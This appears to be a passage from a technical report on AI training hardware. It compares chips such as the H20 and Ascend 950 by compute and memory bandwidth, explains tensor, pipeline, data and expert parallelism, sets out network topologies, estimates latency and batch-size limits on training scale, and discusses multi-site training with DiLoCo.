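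### Two chips that separate arithmetic from bandwidth

Nvidia's H20 can do about 15% as much arithmetic as the H200, according to ChinaTalk, or about 148 trillion BF16 operations per second. But its memory bandwidth, 4 terabytes per second, is higher than the H100's. Its crossover is therefore only 37 operations per byte.

Pretraining is limited by arithmetic, so it would take nearly seven H20s to match one H100. For generation with small batches, one H20 is about 19% faster than an H100. The H100 becomes faster above an intensity of about 44, or a batch of roughly 44 answers if the KV cache is small. ChinaTalk's judgement that the H20 is arguably the better chip for serving models therefore holds for small batches and long texts, but less so for a busy service that can fill large batches.

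Reinforcement learning falls in between. Suppose a step on H100s spends 72% of its time on generation, limited only by memory bandwidth, and 28% on work limited by arithmetic. The same number of H20s would take about 2.5 times as long, so each H20 would be worth about 0.4 of an H100 for this job, compared with 0.15 in a count of H100-equivalents. This estimate favours the H20 because it assumes that batches never get large enough for arithmetic to limit generation.

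Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions that use the same logic die but different memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes at 1.6 terabytes per second, and the 950DT has 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second. Both peak at about 1,000 trillion operations per second in 8-bit formats. To reach that peak, a workload must do about 625 operations per byte of memory traffic on the 950PR, but only 250 on the 950DT. Above 625 operations per byte the two chips have the same ceiling, and below 250 the 950DT is 2.5 times as fast.

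Xu presented the split as a way to match chips to jobs, with the cheaper 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems and the 950DT for generation and training. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of HBM also influenced the split. A purported image of the 950PR shows its memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and the chip's memory bandwidth is half that of the older 910C. Both explanations can be true, because slow memory hurts prefill the least.

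Xu groups training with generation, which seems to conflict with Ma and Patterson, who group it with prefill. The large multiplications of pretraining would indeed run well on a 950PR. But the chip would handle finely sliced matrices and low-intensity steps less well, and it would be slow at the generation that reinforcement learning requires. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, is the safer choice for a lab that does both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

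The 950DT has a fifth of the B300's 8-bit arithmetic throughput but half its memory bandwidth. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two offer equal bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT and 950PR each count as about half an H100-equivalent, although the 950DT can generate text up to 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR.

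## How chips are connected, and what different network designs can do

Training spreads one model over many chips, so even a chip with fast enough memory can sit idle while it waits for data from another chip. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined production training jobs that ran on 384 to 1,664 GPUs at a partner company, in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*. For the five models they studied, communication took up to 20%, 27%, 43%, 53% and 55% of the time of a training step. The data that chips exchange depends on how engineers divide the model, so a network that suits one division can be slow for another.

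### Four ways to divide the work

Large runs combine several methods. For Llama 3.1 405B, Xu and colleagues report that Meta split each layer across eight chips and divided the layers into 16 stages. One copy of the model therefore occupied 128 chips, and a cluster of 16,384 chips would hold 128 copies.

Engineers call this use of many copies data parallelism. Once per step, the copies combine their gradients in an all-reduce, which adds up the numbers from every chip and gives each chip the total. The amount of data depends on how many parameters a chip holds. For Llama that is about 3.2 billion, or 6.3 gigabytes of gradients in BF16. Bandwidth limits this exchange because it consists of a few very large transfers. Chips can do part of the exchange during computation by sending the last layers' gradients while they still compute those of earlier layers.

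Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across several chips. Each chip computes only part of the layer's result, so the group has to combine the parts, in an operation called an all-reduce, before it can go on. Li and colleagues count four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The chips repeat these for every micro-batch (a small portion of the batch that goes through the model together). The data they exchange are activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. With 8,192 tokens in a micro-batch, each of Llama's all-reduces covers 268 megabytes, and the chips usually have no other work to do while they wait for it to finish. Bandwidth therefore limits training, while delay limits text generation, because its messages are tiny.

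Pipeline parallelism gives successive groups of layers to different chips. Each stage sends its activations to the next, and a gradient of the same size comes back later. These transfers are small, but a late one leaves the next stage idle. More time is lost at the start and end of each step, when some stages have nothing to work on. With p stages and m micro-batches, the idle share of the step is about (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m), which is 48% for 16 stages and 16 micro-batches. Engineers can reduce it by giving each stage several separate groups of layers. Four groups per stage would cut the idle share to about 19% but send four times as much data between stages.

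Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. At each expert layer, the chips send tokens to the experts chosen for them and then send the results back. Both steps are all-to-all exchanges, in which every chip may have different data for every other chip. The backward pass repeats both. Xu and colleagues work out an example for DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1. If a chip has 512 tokens and each goes to eight experts on other chips, it sends 59 megabytes and gets about as much back. Bandwidth limits the speed of exchanges this large, while delay limits the smaller ones in text generation. The traffic is also uneven because some experts receive more tokens than others, and the busiest chip can hold up the rest.

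### How long one exchange takes

A common way to do an all-reduce is to arrange the N chips in a ring and cut the data into N pieces. In each round, every chip passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. After N − 1 rounds each chip has the complete sum for one piece. The chips then need another N − 1 rounds to pass the finished pieces around. Each chip has sent 2(N − 1) pieces, each 1/N of the data, so:

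**time ≈ 2(N − 1)/N × data size ÷ bandwidth + 2(N − 1) × delay per round**

The factor in the first term hardly changes with the number of chips. It is 1.75 for eight chips and 1.97 for 72, and it never exceeds 2. But the delay term keeps growing with N.

If 72 chips each hold a copy of a model with eight billion parameters, each has 16 gigabytes of gradients to combine and must send 31.6 gigabytes to do so. Inside one NVL72 rack of Blackwell GPUs, at 900 gigabytes per second, that takes 35 milliseconds. If each chip were in a different rack and used the scale-out network at 100 gigabytes per second, it would take 316 milliseconds. If each round has a fixed delay of 5 microseconds, the 142 rounds add only 0.7 milliseconds in either case.

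GPUs in several racks can reduce traffic on the slow network between racks by first combining their gradients within each rack. Suppose ten full racks hold 720 copies of the model, one per GPU. The GPUs in each rack add up their gradients over the fast links, which leaves each GPU with the rack's total for one seventy-second of the gradients. Each GPU then exchanges only that piece with its counterparts in the other racks, and the GPUs in each rack share the results with one another. The two steps inside the rack take 35 milliseconds in total, and the step between racks takes 4. A single ring through all 720 GPUs would take about 320 milliseconds, because the links between racks would limit its speed.

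This works for gradients because the chips in a rack can add them together before sending anything outside it. Tokens sent to different experts cannot be combined this way, so expert parallelism gains much less from such a hierarchy.

Delay accounts for most of the communication time when messages are small. In text generation, Llama's activations for one new token take up 33 kilobytes. A ring of eight chips would need 14 rounds to exchange them, which would add 70 microseconds of delay, while the transfer itself would take less than a tenth of a microsecond at 900 gigabytes per second. Xu and colleagues calculate that a responsive service has only 4 to 10 microseconds for each exchange, since every token requires about 250 of them. The system therefore needs shorter delays and fewer rounds, because doubling the bandwidth would save almost no time.

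Real links also fall somewhat short of their rated speed. On servers with Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation), Li and colleagues found that it took 128-megabyte messages to fill the links, and that an all-reduce among four GPUs reached about 94% of the links' capacity. Real times would therefore be slightly longer than those given above.

### Why tensor traffic stays on the fastest links

The table shows the same calculation for a full Llama step, assuming that each copy of the model processes 16 micro-batches of 8,192 tokens. The calculation leaves out delay and any overlap with computation.

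| Division | What a chip sends | How often | Data sent per chip per step | Time at 900 GB/s | Time at 100 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor (8 chips) | Activations and their gradients | Four all-reduces per layer and micro-batch | 237 GB | 0.26 s | 2.4 s |
| Pipeline (16 stages) | Activations forward, gradients back | Once each way per micro-batch | 8.6 GB | 0.01 s | 0.09 s |
| Data (128 copies) | Parameter gradients | One all-reduce per step | 12.6 GB | 0.01 s | 0.13 s |

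At peak speed, a B300 would take about one second to do the arithmetic for this step. Tensor parallelism would more than triple that time over the scale-out network, but adds about a quarter inside the rack. The gradient exchange adds 13% even over the scale-out network, and much of it can overlap with the backward pass. Engineers therefore keep tensor groups inside a scale-up domain and let the pipeline and data groups span the wider cluster.

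Tensor parallelism accounts for 92% of the data in this example. Li and colleagues found that its share was more than 99% in dense models of 39 to 145 billion parameters. In *UB-Mesh* (2025), Liao, Liu and colleagues at Huawei analysed one of the company's own mixture-of-experts models, which has two trillion parameters. Tensor parallelism produced 53% of its traffic, and sequence parallelism, which divides long texts among chips, produced 44%. Expert parallelism produced only 1.5%.

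Huawei's engineers concluded that a network needs most of its bandwidth over short distances. But the mix of traffic depends on how engineers divide a model. According to Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3's training used no tensor parallelism and spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Most of its traffic probably went to and from experts on other servers, so a network planned around the 97% figure might suit such a model less well.

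### What two distant chips can count on

Manufacturers usually advertise injection bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can send into the network per second. Another chip may receive the data more slowly, depending on the links between the two chips and the other traffic on those links. In a non-blocking network, all chips can send at full speed at the same time to any other chips, as long as no two send to the same one. A blocking network has lower-capacity links somewhere in the middle. Distant pairs of chips share these links, so their transfers slow down when traffic is heavy.

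Bisection bandwidth is the total bandwidth between two halves of a network, divided where the connection between them is weakest. According to Epoch AI, the 36 GPUs in one half of an NVL72 rack of Blackwell GPUs can send a total of 32.4 terabytes per second, and the switches can carry all of it to the other half.

Non-blocking networks get expensive as they grow. Linking every chip directly to every other requires no switches, but it takes 2,556 links for 72 chips and more than 33 million for 8,192. A single layer of switches needs far fewer links, but the number of ports on a switch limits how many chips it can connect. Xu and colleagues list three current specifications that allow up to 1,024 chips with a single layer. Larger systems need a second layer, which lengthens the path between chips and usually requires optical cables.

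The usual network between racks is a fat tree, which has several layers of switches and enough capacity towards the top to avoid a bottleneck. Yoshizawa (2026) points out in *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* that a non-blocking fat tree gives every pair of computers the same capacity. AI training does not need equal capacity, because most chips exchange data with only a few others. Designers can therefore save money by giving it up, but the network may then be slow for models that communicate differently.

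### Nvidia's rack and Google's torus

Nvidia connects few chips but gives each one high bandwidth. Copper cables and switches join the 72 GPUs of an NVL72 into one non-blocking network. Nvidia's switches can also add up gradients, so a GPU can send its gradients to a switch once and get the total back, instead of sending nearly twice as much data around a ring.

Racks with Rubin GPUs are now in full production. NVIDIA's current specifications give each GPU 3 terabytes per second on the rack's links. NVIDIA counts both directions, so each GPU can send 1.5 terabytes per second. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives an earlier figure of 3.6 terabytes per second, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of 1.8 each way. It is unclear why the figure fell. A Rubin GPU can send 225 gigabytes per second outside the rack, so bandwidth drops by a factor of about 6.7 at the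 edge of the rack instead of nine.

Link bandwidth grew less than low-precision compute from the B300 to Rubin. A Rubin GPU has 1.7 times the B300's bandwidth inside the rack, but 3.5 times its peak dense FP8 throughput. It therefore has less than half as much link bandwidth per FP8 operation, so communication that hardly mattered on Blackwell could slow FP8 training on Rubin.

Google connects far more chips, with no switches on most of the paths. Its TPUs form a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip has links to six neighbours and the links at each edge wrap around to the opposite side. The current generation, TPU7x (also called Ironwood), connects up to 9,216 chips. Optical circuit switches, which redirect beams of light from one fibre to another without reading the data, join cubes of 64 chips. Yoshizawa writes that the switching takes milliseconds and the full reconfiguration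 can take seconds, so operators can rearrange the network for each job but not in response to traffic within a training step.

In a torus, bisection bandwidth can be much lower than injection bandwidth. Google's older TPU v4 system had 4,096 chips. If they formed a cube with 16 chips on each side, cutting it in half would cut 512 links, because every row crosses the cut once in the middle and once where it wraps around. The 2,048 chips in each half would share those 512 links, which is a quarter of a link per chip, while each chip can send data over six links. If all the chips sent data to the opposite half at once, each could use only about 4% of its injection bandwidth.

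A ring all-reduce avoids this problem because each chip sends data only to a neighbour. Dense models therefore run well on a torus. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run on one when their experts are spread over the whole system, so engineers have to place the experts close together.

### Huawei's flat and layered networks

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is non-blocking, like Nvidia's Blackwell NVL72 rack. Optical cables and two layers of switches connect its 384 Ascend 910C chips, and each chip can send about 400 gigabytes per second to any other. It has less than half the NVL72's bandwidth per chip but more than five times as many chips in its fast network.

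Which network is faster depends on what the chips are exchanging. To combine 16 gigabytes of gradients, the 384 chips of a CloudMatrix would need about 80 milliseconds. Five NVL72 racks with 360 GPUs would need about 39 milliseconds, because the GPUs in each rack add up their gradients first. The CloudMatrix is faster for expert traffic. If each chip sends 59 megabytes of tokens to experts spread evenly over the whole system, the CloudMatrix takes 0.15 milliseconds. The five Nvidia racks take 0.47 milliseconds, because each GPU has to send four-fifths of its data out of the rack at 100 gigabytes per second. Software could cut the Nvidia time roughly in half by sending each token only once to a rack and copying it there. These estimates exclude the difference in arithmetic speed between the chips.

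The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, has 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network of that size and uses the layered UB-Mesh design instead. Liao and colleagues describe how it works:

- A board holds eight chips with direct links between all of them.
- Eight boards make a rack of 64 chips. Each chip also has direct links to the chips in the same position on the other seven boards, and data for the remaining chips passes through one chip on the way.
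- Sixteen racks make a pod of 1,024 chips. The racks form a four-by-four grid, and each has direct links to the others in its row and column.
- Large switches connect the pods to one another.

The chips forward data for one another, and the software can split a transfer among several routes to use links that would otherwise be idle. About 87% of the cables are ordinary copper ones around a metre long. Liao and colleagues estimate that the design needs 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a non-blocking network, and reduces training speed by no more than 7%.

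That 7% comes from Huawei's own simulator, which its engineers calibrated against prototype hardware. In one test, they varied only the network inside the racks. Racks with direct links trained models of up to ten trillion parameters at 93.2% to 95.9% of the speed of fully switched racks. This supports the design of the rack but provides little evidence about traffic between distant racks, because the network between racks was the same in every case.

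| System | Chips in the fast network | Injection bandwidth per chip, each way | Non-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1,500 GB/s | Yes |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | about 400 GB/s | Yes |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | about 1,000 GB/s | No |

The SuperPoD seems to beat Blackwell's rack, with slightly more bandwidth per chip and over a hundred times as many chips. But its figure of 1,000 gigabytes per second covers only how much data each chip can send into the network. Data for a distant chip passes through links that thousands of other chips also use. Epoch AI says Huawei has not published the bisection bandwidth or the bandwidth between pairs of chips, and without them outsiders cannot tell how well the whole system works. Its performance will also depend on whether software can keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips.

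The prototype in Liao and colleagues' paper allows a rough estimate of each chip's bandwidth outside its rack. Each chip has 72 data lanes, but a rack of 64 chips has only 1,024 lanes leading out of it, or 16 per chip. If the Ascend 950's bandwidth comes from 72 equal lanes, each chip would have about 220 gigabytes per second outside its rack when all the others are sending too. Links to other racks in the same pod appear to use 768 of the 1,024 lanes, which would leave four lanes per chip, or about 55 gigabytes per second, for traffic between pods. That would be less than a Blackwell GPU has on its scale-out network. A chip could send faster when other chips' lanes are idle, and Huawei may have changed the layout since 2025. Still, the estimate suggests that the 8,192 chips are not one fast domain in the sense that Nvidia's 72 are.

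Epoch AI thinks a large, layered system could still be useful for serving mixture-of-experts models. When the experts are spread over many chips, each chip holds fewer of them, and the messages are so small that how many a chip can handle per second matters more than its bandwidth. Training sends many tokens at once, as in Xu and colleagues' example of 59 megabytes per chip, so the low bandwidth between pods would matter more.

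### Whether topology or bandwidth matters more

A network's topology is the pattern of its links. *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) simulated changes to both topology and link speed. The topology test started with 20 to 36 chips similar to the H100, arranged in a flat grid on a single wafer, with links of 750 gigabytes per second between neighbours. It compared this grid with a torus, which adds wrap-around links of the same speed, and with a network that links every chip directly to every other. The fully connected network had the same total bandwidth per chip as the grid, but divided it among more, slower links. For each network, the program searched for the fastest way to divide the model among the chips.

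Both alternatives made inference faster, but neither helped training. Full connection sped up inference by as much as 3.2 times for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 3.9 times for GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model. Karfakis and colleagues attribute the difference between inference and training to message size. Inference sends small messages, so it gains from shorter paths and less congestion, while training sends large messages and needs more total bandwidth. Full connection added no total bandwidth, and the torus's extra links added little that was usable.

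Their other simulation changed the bandwidth and kept the topology. It modeled training Llama 3.1 405B on 128 to 4,096 GPUs, with either 400 or 200 gigabytes per second leaving each server. The slower network made no difference up to 2,048 GPUs, but at 4,096 training took 1.64 times as long on it. The amount of work per step was fixed, so each GPU in a larger cluster had less arithmetic to do between exchanges, and the network eventually became the bottleneck.

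In 124 comparisons with published measurements, the simulator's average error was 10%. But the topology test had at most 36 chips, and at that size the longest path is only ten links even in a plain grid. In a torus of 4,096 chips, the longest path is 24 links, and the topology determines how much bandwidth distant chips have. The result is a good reason to prefer faster links over a richer pattern of links when a few dozen chips train a model together, but it does not show that a layered network of 8,192 chips would train a model as fast as a non-blocking one.

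## How far one training run can be spread

Even with a good network, doubling the number of chips does not always halve the training time. In the Llama example above, 128 copies of the model each process 16 micro-batches of 8,192 tokens, for a total of 16.8 million tokens per step. At that rate, 15.6 trillion tokens take about 930,000 steps, so each step can take 5.6 seconds if the run is to last 60 days. A lab with twice the chips can try to finish each step in 2.8 seconds, or it can double the batch and take half as many steps. Both approaches work at first, but the gains shrink as the lab adds more chips.

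### Why extra chips stop helping

To finish a step faster, the chips have to split the same work into smaller pieces, which takes more memory traffic and communication per operation. The work also has to happen in order, because each layer needs the output of the layer before it and each step needs the parameters from the previous step. However many chips share a layer, a step takes at least as long as one small piece of data takes to pass through all the layers and back.

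Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but they also have a limit. A batch is a sample of text, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change. More tokens reduce the noise. Once the estimate is accurate, further tokens hardly change it, and the chips that process them add little. Researchers call the size at which returns start to diminish sharply the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use an approximation from 2018:

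**progress per step = largest possible progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)**

Suppose the critical batch size is 10 million tokens. Doubling the batch from 1 million tokens to 2 million gives 1.8 times as much progress per step, so doubling the chips nearly halves the number of steps. Doubling the batch from 10 million to 20 million gives only 1.33 times as much progress per step, and doubling it from 100 million to 200 million gives only 1.05 times as much.

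The critical batch size grows as the model improves. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured this growth within training runs and cites earlier findings that the best fixed batch grows with the square root of the number of training tokens. Model size matters much less, according to *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026). Under the square-root rule, a run with 100 times as many tokens can use batches 10 times as large, but it still needs 10 times as many steps.

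The limit also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the usual optimiser, AdamW, with a newer one, Muon, on a 72-billion-parameter model. The AdamW run used batches of 25 million tokens, and Muon reached a lower error with batches twice that size.

### A 2024 estimate of the limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a simulator. Its main inputs were:

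- a training time of three months and 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio from a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a given amount of computation;
- a simplified model whose number of layers grows slowly with its size;
- a batch of about four million tokens for a model like GPT-3, growing with the sixth root of the training operations;
- H100s in servers of eight, with NVLink inside each server and a slower network between servers.

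For each size of run, the program tries every combination of the four kinds of parallelism to find the smallest cluster that can finish in time. It does not model chip failures, so its results are optimistic.

When a training run for a dense model on H100s reaches about 2 × 10^28 operations, utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The older A100 reaches that threshold at a slightly larger size, 3 × 10^28, because arithmetic speed increased more than bandwidth between the A100 and the H100. Larger runs are possible, but they waste more of each chip's capacity. Doubling the cluster makes training roughly 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast while bandwidth is the constraint, but adding chips does not speed up training once delay becomes the constraint.

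That second constraint produces a hard limit, which takes only a few lines to derive:

1. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens. With B tokens per batch, that takes 20N ÷ B steps.
2. Each layer has two matrix multiplications in the forward pass, and the paper allows the same number of delays in the backward pass. A model with L layers therefore has 4L delays in each step, one after another.
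3. If each delay is at least t, the whole run takes at least 80NLt ÷ B.

Setting this equal to the available training time gives the largest possible model:

**N = training time × B ÷ (80 × L × t)**

The paper uses four million tokens per batch, 100 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds to cover the fixed delays of a matrix multiplication and the network. Each step would last 3.6 milliseconds, compared with 5.6 seconds in the Llama example. The largest model that could be trained in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, would have about 430 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × N × 20N operations, or about 2 × 10^31, where N is the number of parameters and 20N is the number of training tokens.

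The result varies with the square of the batch size and the inverse square of the delay, so a tenfold error in either changes it a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the result accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

### What has changed since 2024

Batches have grown most clearly. DeepSeek-V3 trained with up to 63 million tokens per batch, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. With that figure, the formula gives a latency limit about 250 times higher. The simulator already included some batch growth, to about 27 million tokens for a dense run of 2 × 10^28 operations, so its gain would be smaller. In Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, utilisation falls at about 3 × 10^30 operations instead of 2 × 10^28 under a rule close to the square-root rule.

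Scale-up domains have grown from eight GPUs to 72 in Nvidia's racks. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tested an extreme case in which every H100 in the cluster was linked at NVLink speed, and utilisation stayed high for training runs of up to 4 × 10^29 operations. A 72-GPU rack should capture some of that gain, although its GPUs also do more arithmetic and therefore need more data.

The paper's bandwidth formula assumes 16-bit arithmetic. If a run used 8-bit numbers throughout, chips and links could both handle twice as many numbers per second, and by the formula the run could be four times as large before utilisation falls. The gain would be smaller if the chips still exchanged some data in 16-bit, and the latency limit would not change.

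Training on more tokens per parameter, by contrast, has lowered the limits. Developers now often train smaller models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI cites open models with up to 480 tokens per active parameter. At 500 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the same latency formula gives a limit 25 times lower, although the larger dataset would also allow larger batches.

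| Run or limit | Operations | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 1 |
| Grok 4, xAI's model (Epoch AI's estimate) | about 5 × 10^26 | 5 |
| Anthropic's next, larger pretraining run (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 15 |
| Utilisation falls on H100s (2024 model) | 2 × 10^28 | 200 |
| Latency limit (2024 model) | 2 × 10^31 | 200,000 |

Neither limit constrains training in 2026, because labs would run short of chips first. At the efficiency used in the earlier tables, a 90-day run of 2 × 10^28 operations would need 7.2 million H100s, about four times OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. If frontier runs grew four- to fivefold a year from Nesov's figure for early 2027, they would reach the first limit around the end of 2028, or later if the larger batches and faster networks help as much as the formulas suggest.

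### Joining sites with fast fibre

A lab may have enough chips for a run but not enough electricity to power them all in one place. Data parallelism is the easiest way to divide the run, because each site keeps complete copies of the model and only gradients have to travel between sites.

Suppose two sites 1,000 kilometres apart each hold half the copies in the Llama example. Each site must send the other its gradients, which come to 6.5 terabits for 405 billion parameters in BF16. If the exchange is to add no more than 5% to the 5.6-second step, it has to finish within 0.28 seconds. Light travels through 1,000 kilometres of fibre in 5 milliseconds, so distance adds little delay. The link needs to carry about 24 terabits per second in each direction.

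That is possible with a single pair of optical fibres, which can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, or 51 terabits per second in total. But the companies would have to reserve the fibre for training. On an ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second, each exchange would take almost 11 minutes.

Epoch AI made a similar estimate for a much larger hypothetical run, with 23 sites around a 4,800-kilometre ring and 10 gigawatts of total power. The model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, training takes about 1.8 million steps, so a 100-day run allows 4.8 seconds per step. The sites exchange about 1.15 petabits of gradients at each step. Links of 6 petabits per second can carry that in about 190 milliseconds, and the signal's trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds. The run would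 therefore take less than five days longer than at one site, even if the chips stopped computing during each exchange.

The network would cost about $410 million, according to Epoch AI, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centres. But each link would have 30 times the bandwidth of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable.

This estimate depends on the batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. With DeepSeek-V3's largest batch, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange would lengthen training by about 80% unless it overlapped with computation. More bandwidth would shorten the exchange, but the 24-millisecond trip alone would still add 9%. Long-distance training therefore also depends on how large batches can become.

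### What companies have disclosed

Google has split the training of frontier models among data centres since the first Gemini. According to Lockwood's *multicluster training*, it placed copies of the model on groups of 4,096 TPUs in several data centres and trained them synchronously. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 among buildings. Epoch AI suspects it used two to four, close together and possibly on one campus.

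In 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, Epoch AI reports. Nvidia also added multi-site training to the software it offers customers.

In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its new Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart according to GeekWire. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft's technical description, *Infinite scale* (2025), is less specific. It says the network allocates work across the sites, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic data. Microsoft could do that by giving each site a separate task, so the link alone does not prove that one pretraining run has used both sites.

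Microsoft's spending on fibre is better evidence that it wants the option of spreading a training run across several sites. Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, told the publication Transformer that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power, because separate sites need more permits and more complicated engineering, and have more links that can fail.

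### Exchanging updates less often

Sites without fast fibre can exchange updates less often. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average the changes in their parameters. A second optimiser then uses this average like a gradient, combining it with the direction of earlier updates to update a shared model.

In the original DiLoCo experiments, eight groups of chips exchanged updates about once every 500 steps and sent 500 times less data, according to Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training*. But each group still had to send the whole model at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues.

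In the latest version, sites also no longer have to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) adds a central program that collects fragments from whichever groups of chips are ready, waits briefly for others and sends back the combined update. A group that fails or falls behind does not stop the rest. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, training with eight groups kept 88% of the chips' time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even when it could continue without the failed chips.

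In that system, each fragment is exchanged once every 24 steps. If the two Llama sites did the same and cut each number from 16 bits to four, they would need about 12 gigabits per second in each direction, 2,000 times less than before. Exchanging fragments less often accounts for a factor of 24, using shorter numbers for a factor of four, and sending data throughout training instead of during 5% of each step for a factor of 20.

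Four bits per number seem to be enough. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that using four bits raised the error of a two-billion-parameter model by only 0.09%, while using two bits raised it by 32%. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated a 1,000-kilometre fibre link and found that a tiny model needed five bits. A 70-million-parameter language model tolerated a single bit, but Reddy tested only the early part of its training. The tiny model could also miss about 2% of the exchanges with little harm, so the link does not need the near-perfect availability telecoms companies normally provide.

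Training in separate groups can make the model worse because the copies drift apart between exchanges. The table gives average scores on text benchmarks for ordinary training and for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups, without hardware failures.

| Model | Training tokens | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| Dense, 2 billion parameters | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 |
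| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 |

The differences are small and do not all favour ordinary training, but using more groups may lower performance. In the shortest test, going from eight groups to 16 left the text score unchanged but lowered the average score on image tasks from 37.6 to 33.6. Douillard, Rush and colleagues expect larger models and more training tokens to reduce such losses.

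Google also tested the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, with links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional synchronisation. That comparison shows how much slow links hold back conventional training, but it does not measure how much is lost by not having all the chips at one site.

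All these models are small by frontier standards. The five-billion-parameter run in the table took about 3 × 10^22 operations, some 3,000 times fewer than 10^26. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) notes that nobody knows the exact overhead at frontier scale. In its simulations, the overhead was significant only when there were many sites with little memory and low bandwidth.

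### When dispersed chips count towards one run

A country's chips can work almost as one cluster if they are at a few large sites linked by dedicated fibre. One operator also has to control them all at the same time, since chips that are busy serving customers cannot join the run. In the calculations above, the loss is about 5% if the batch is large enough. Google has trained frontier models across several sites, so the approach works at least over whatever distances it used.

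Each site also needs enough memory to hold a copy of the model. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would need about 18,000 H100s at each site, by the same method that gave 102 for Llama. Smaller sites could join such a run only if engineers split the model across sites, which would add long-distance delays within every training step.

Chips on slower links count toward a single run only if DiLoCo works at frontier scale, which is plausible but unproven. The sites don't need identical chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of TPU in one run, although the slowest groups of chips were 18% slower than the fastest. The chips spent 84% of their time on useful work when every group had to wait for the others and 100% when they didn't, with about the same model quality. Both generations came from Google and ran the same software, so the test provides little evidence about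 combining Nvidia and Huawei chips.

Dispersed chips can also help train a model without joining its pretraining run, by generating synthetic data or answers for reinforcement learning. This needs much less communication than pretraining, because each site receives new parameters only from time to time and sends back text.

Suppose a country divides the 100,000 H100-equivalents of the earlier example equally among ten sites. If fast fibre links the sites and the run loses 5% of its throughput, 10^26 operations would take about 34 days instead of 32. If the sites could not be combined, the run would be limited to one site's 10,000 chips and would take about 320 days, which is probably too long to make economic sense.

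## How much of the peak reaches the model

The estimates so far have assumed an MFU of 40% and a productive-time share of 90%, so that 36% of a cluster's peak capacity reaches the model. Meta achieved about the same share when training Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. Other runs, including a recent one on newer Nvidia chips, have reached less than half that share.

### Where a training step loses time

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on training a DeepSeek model with Huawei chips, splits the duration of a step into four parts:

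**step time = computation + communication that computation does not hide + pipeline gaps + other idle time**

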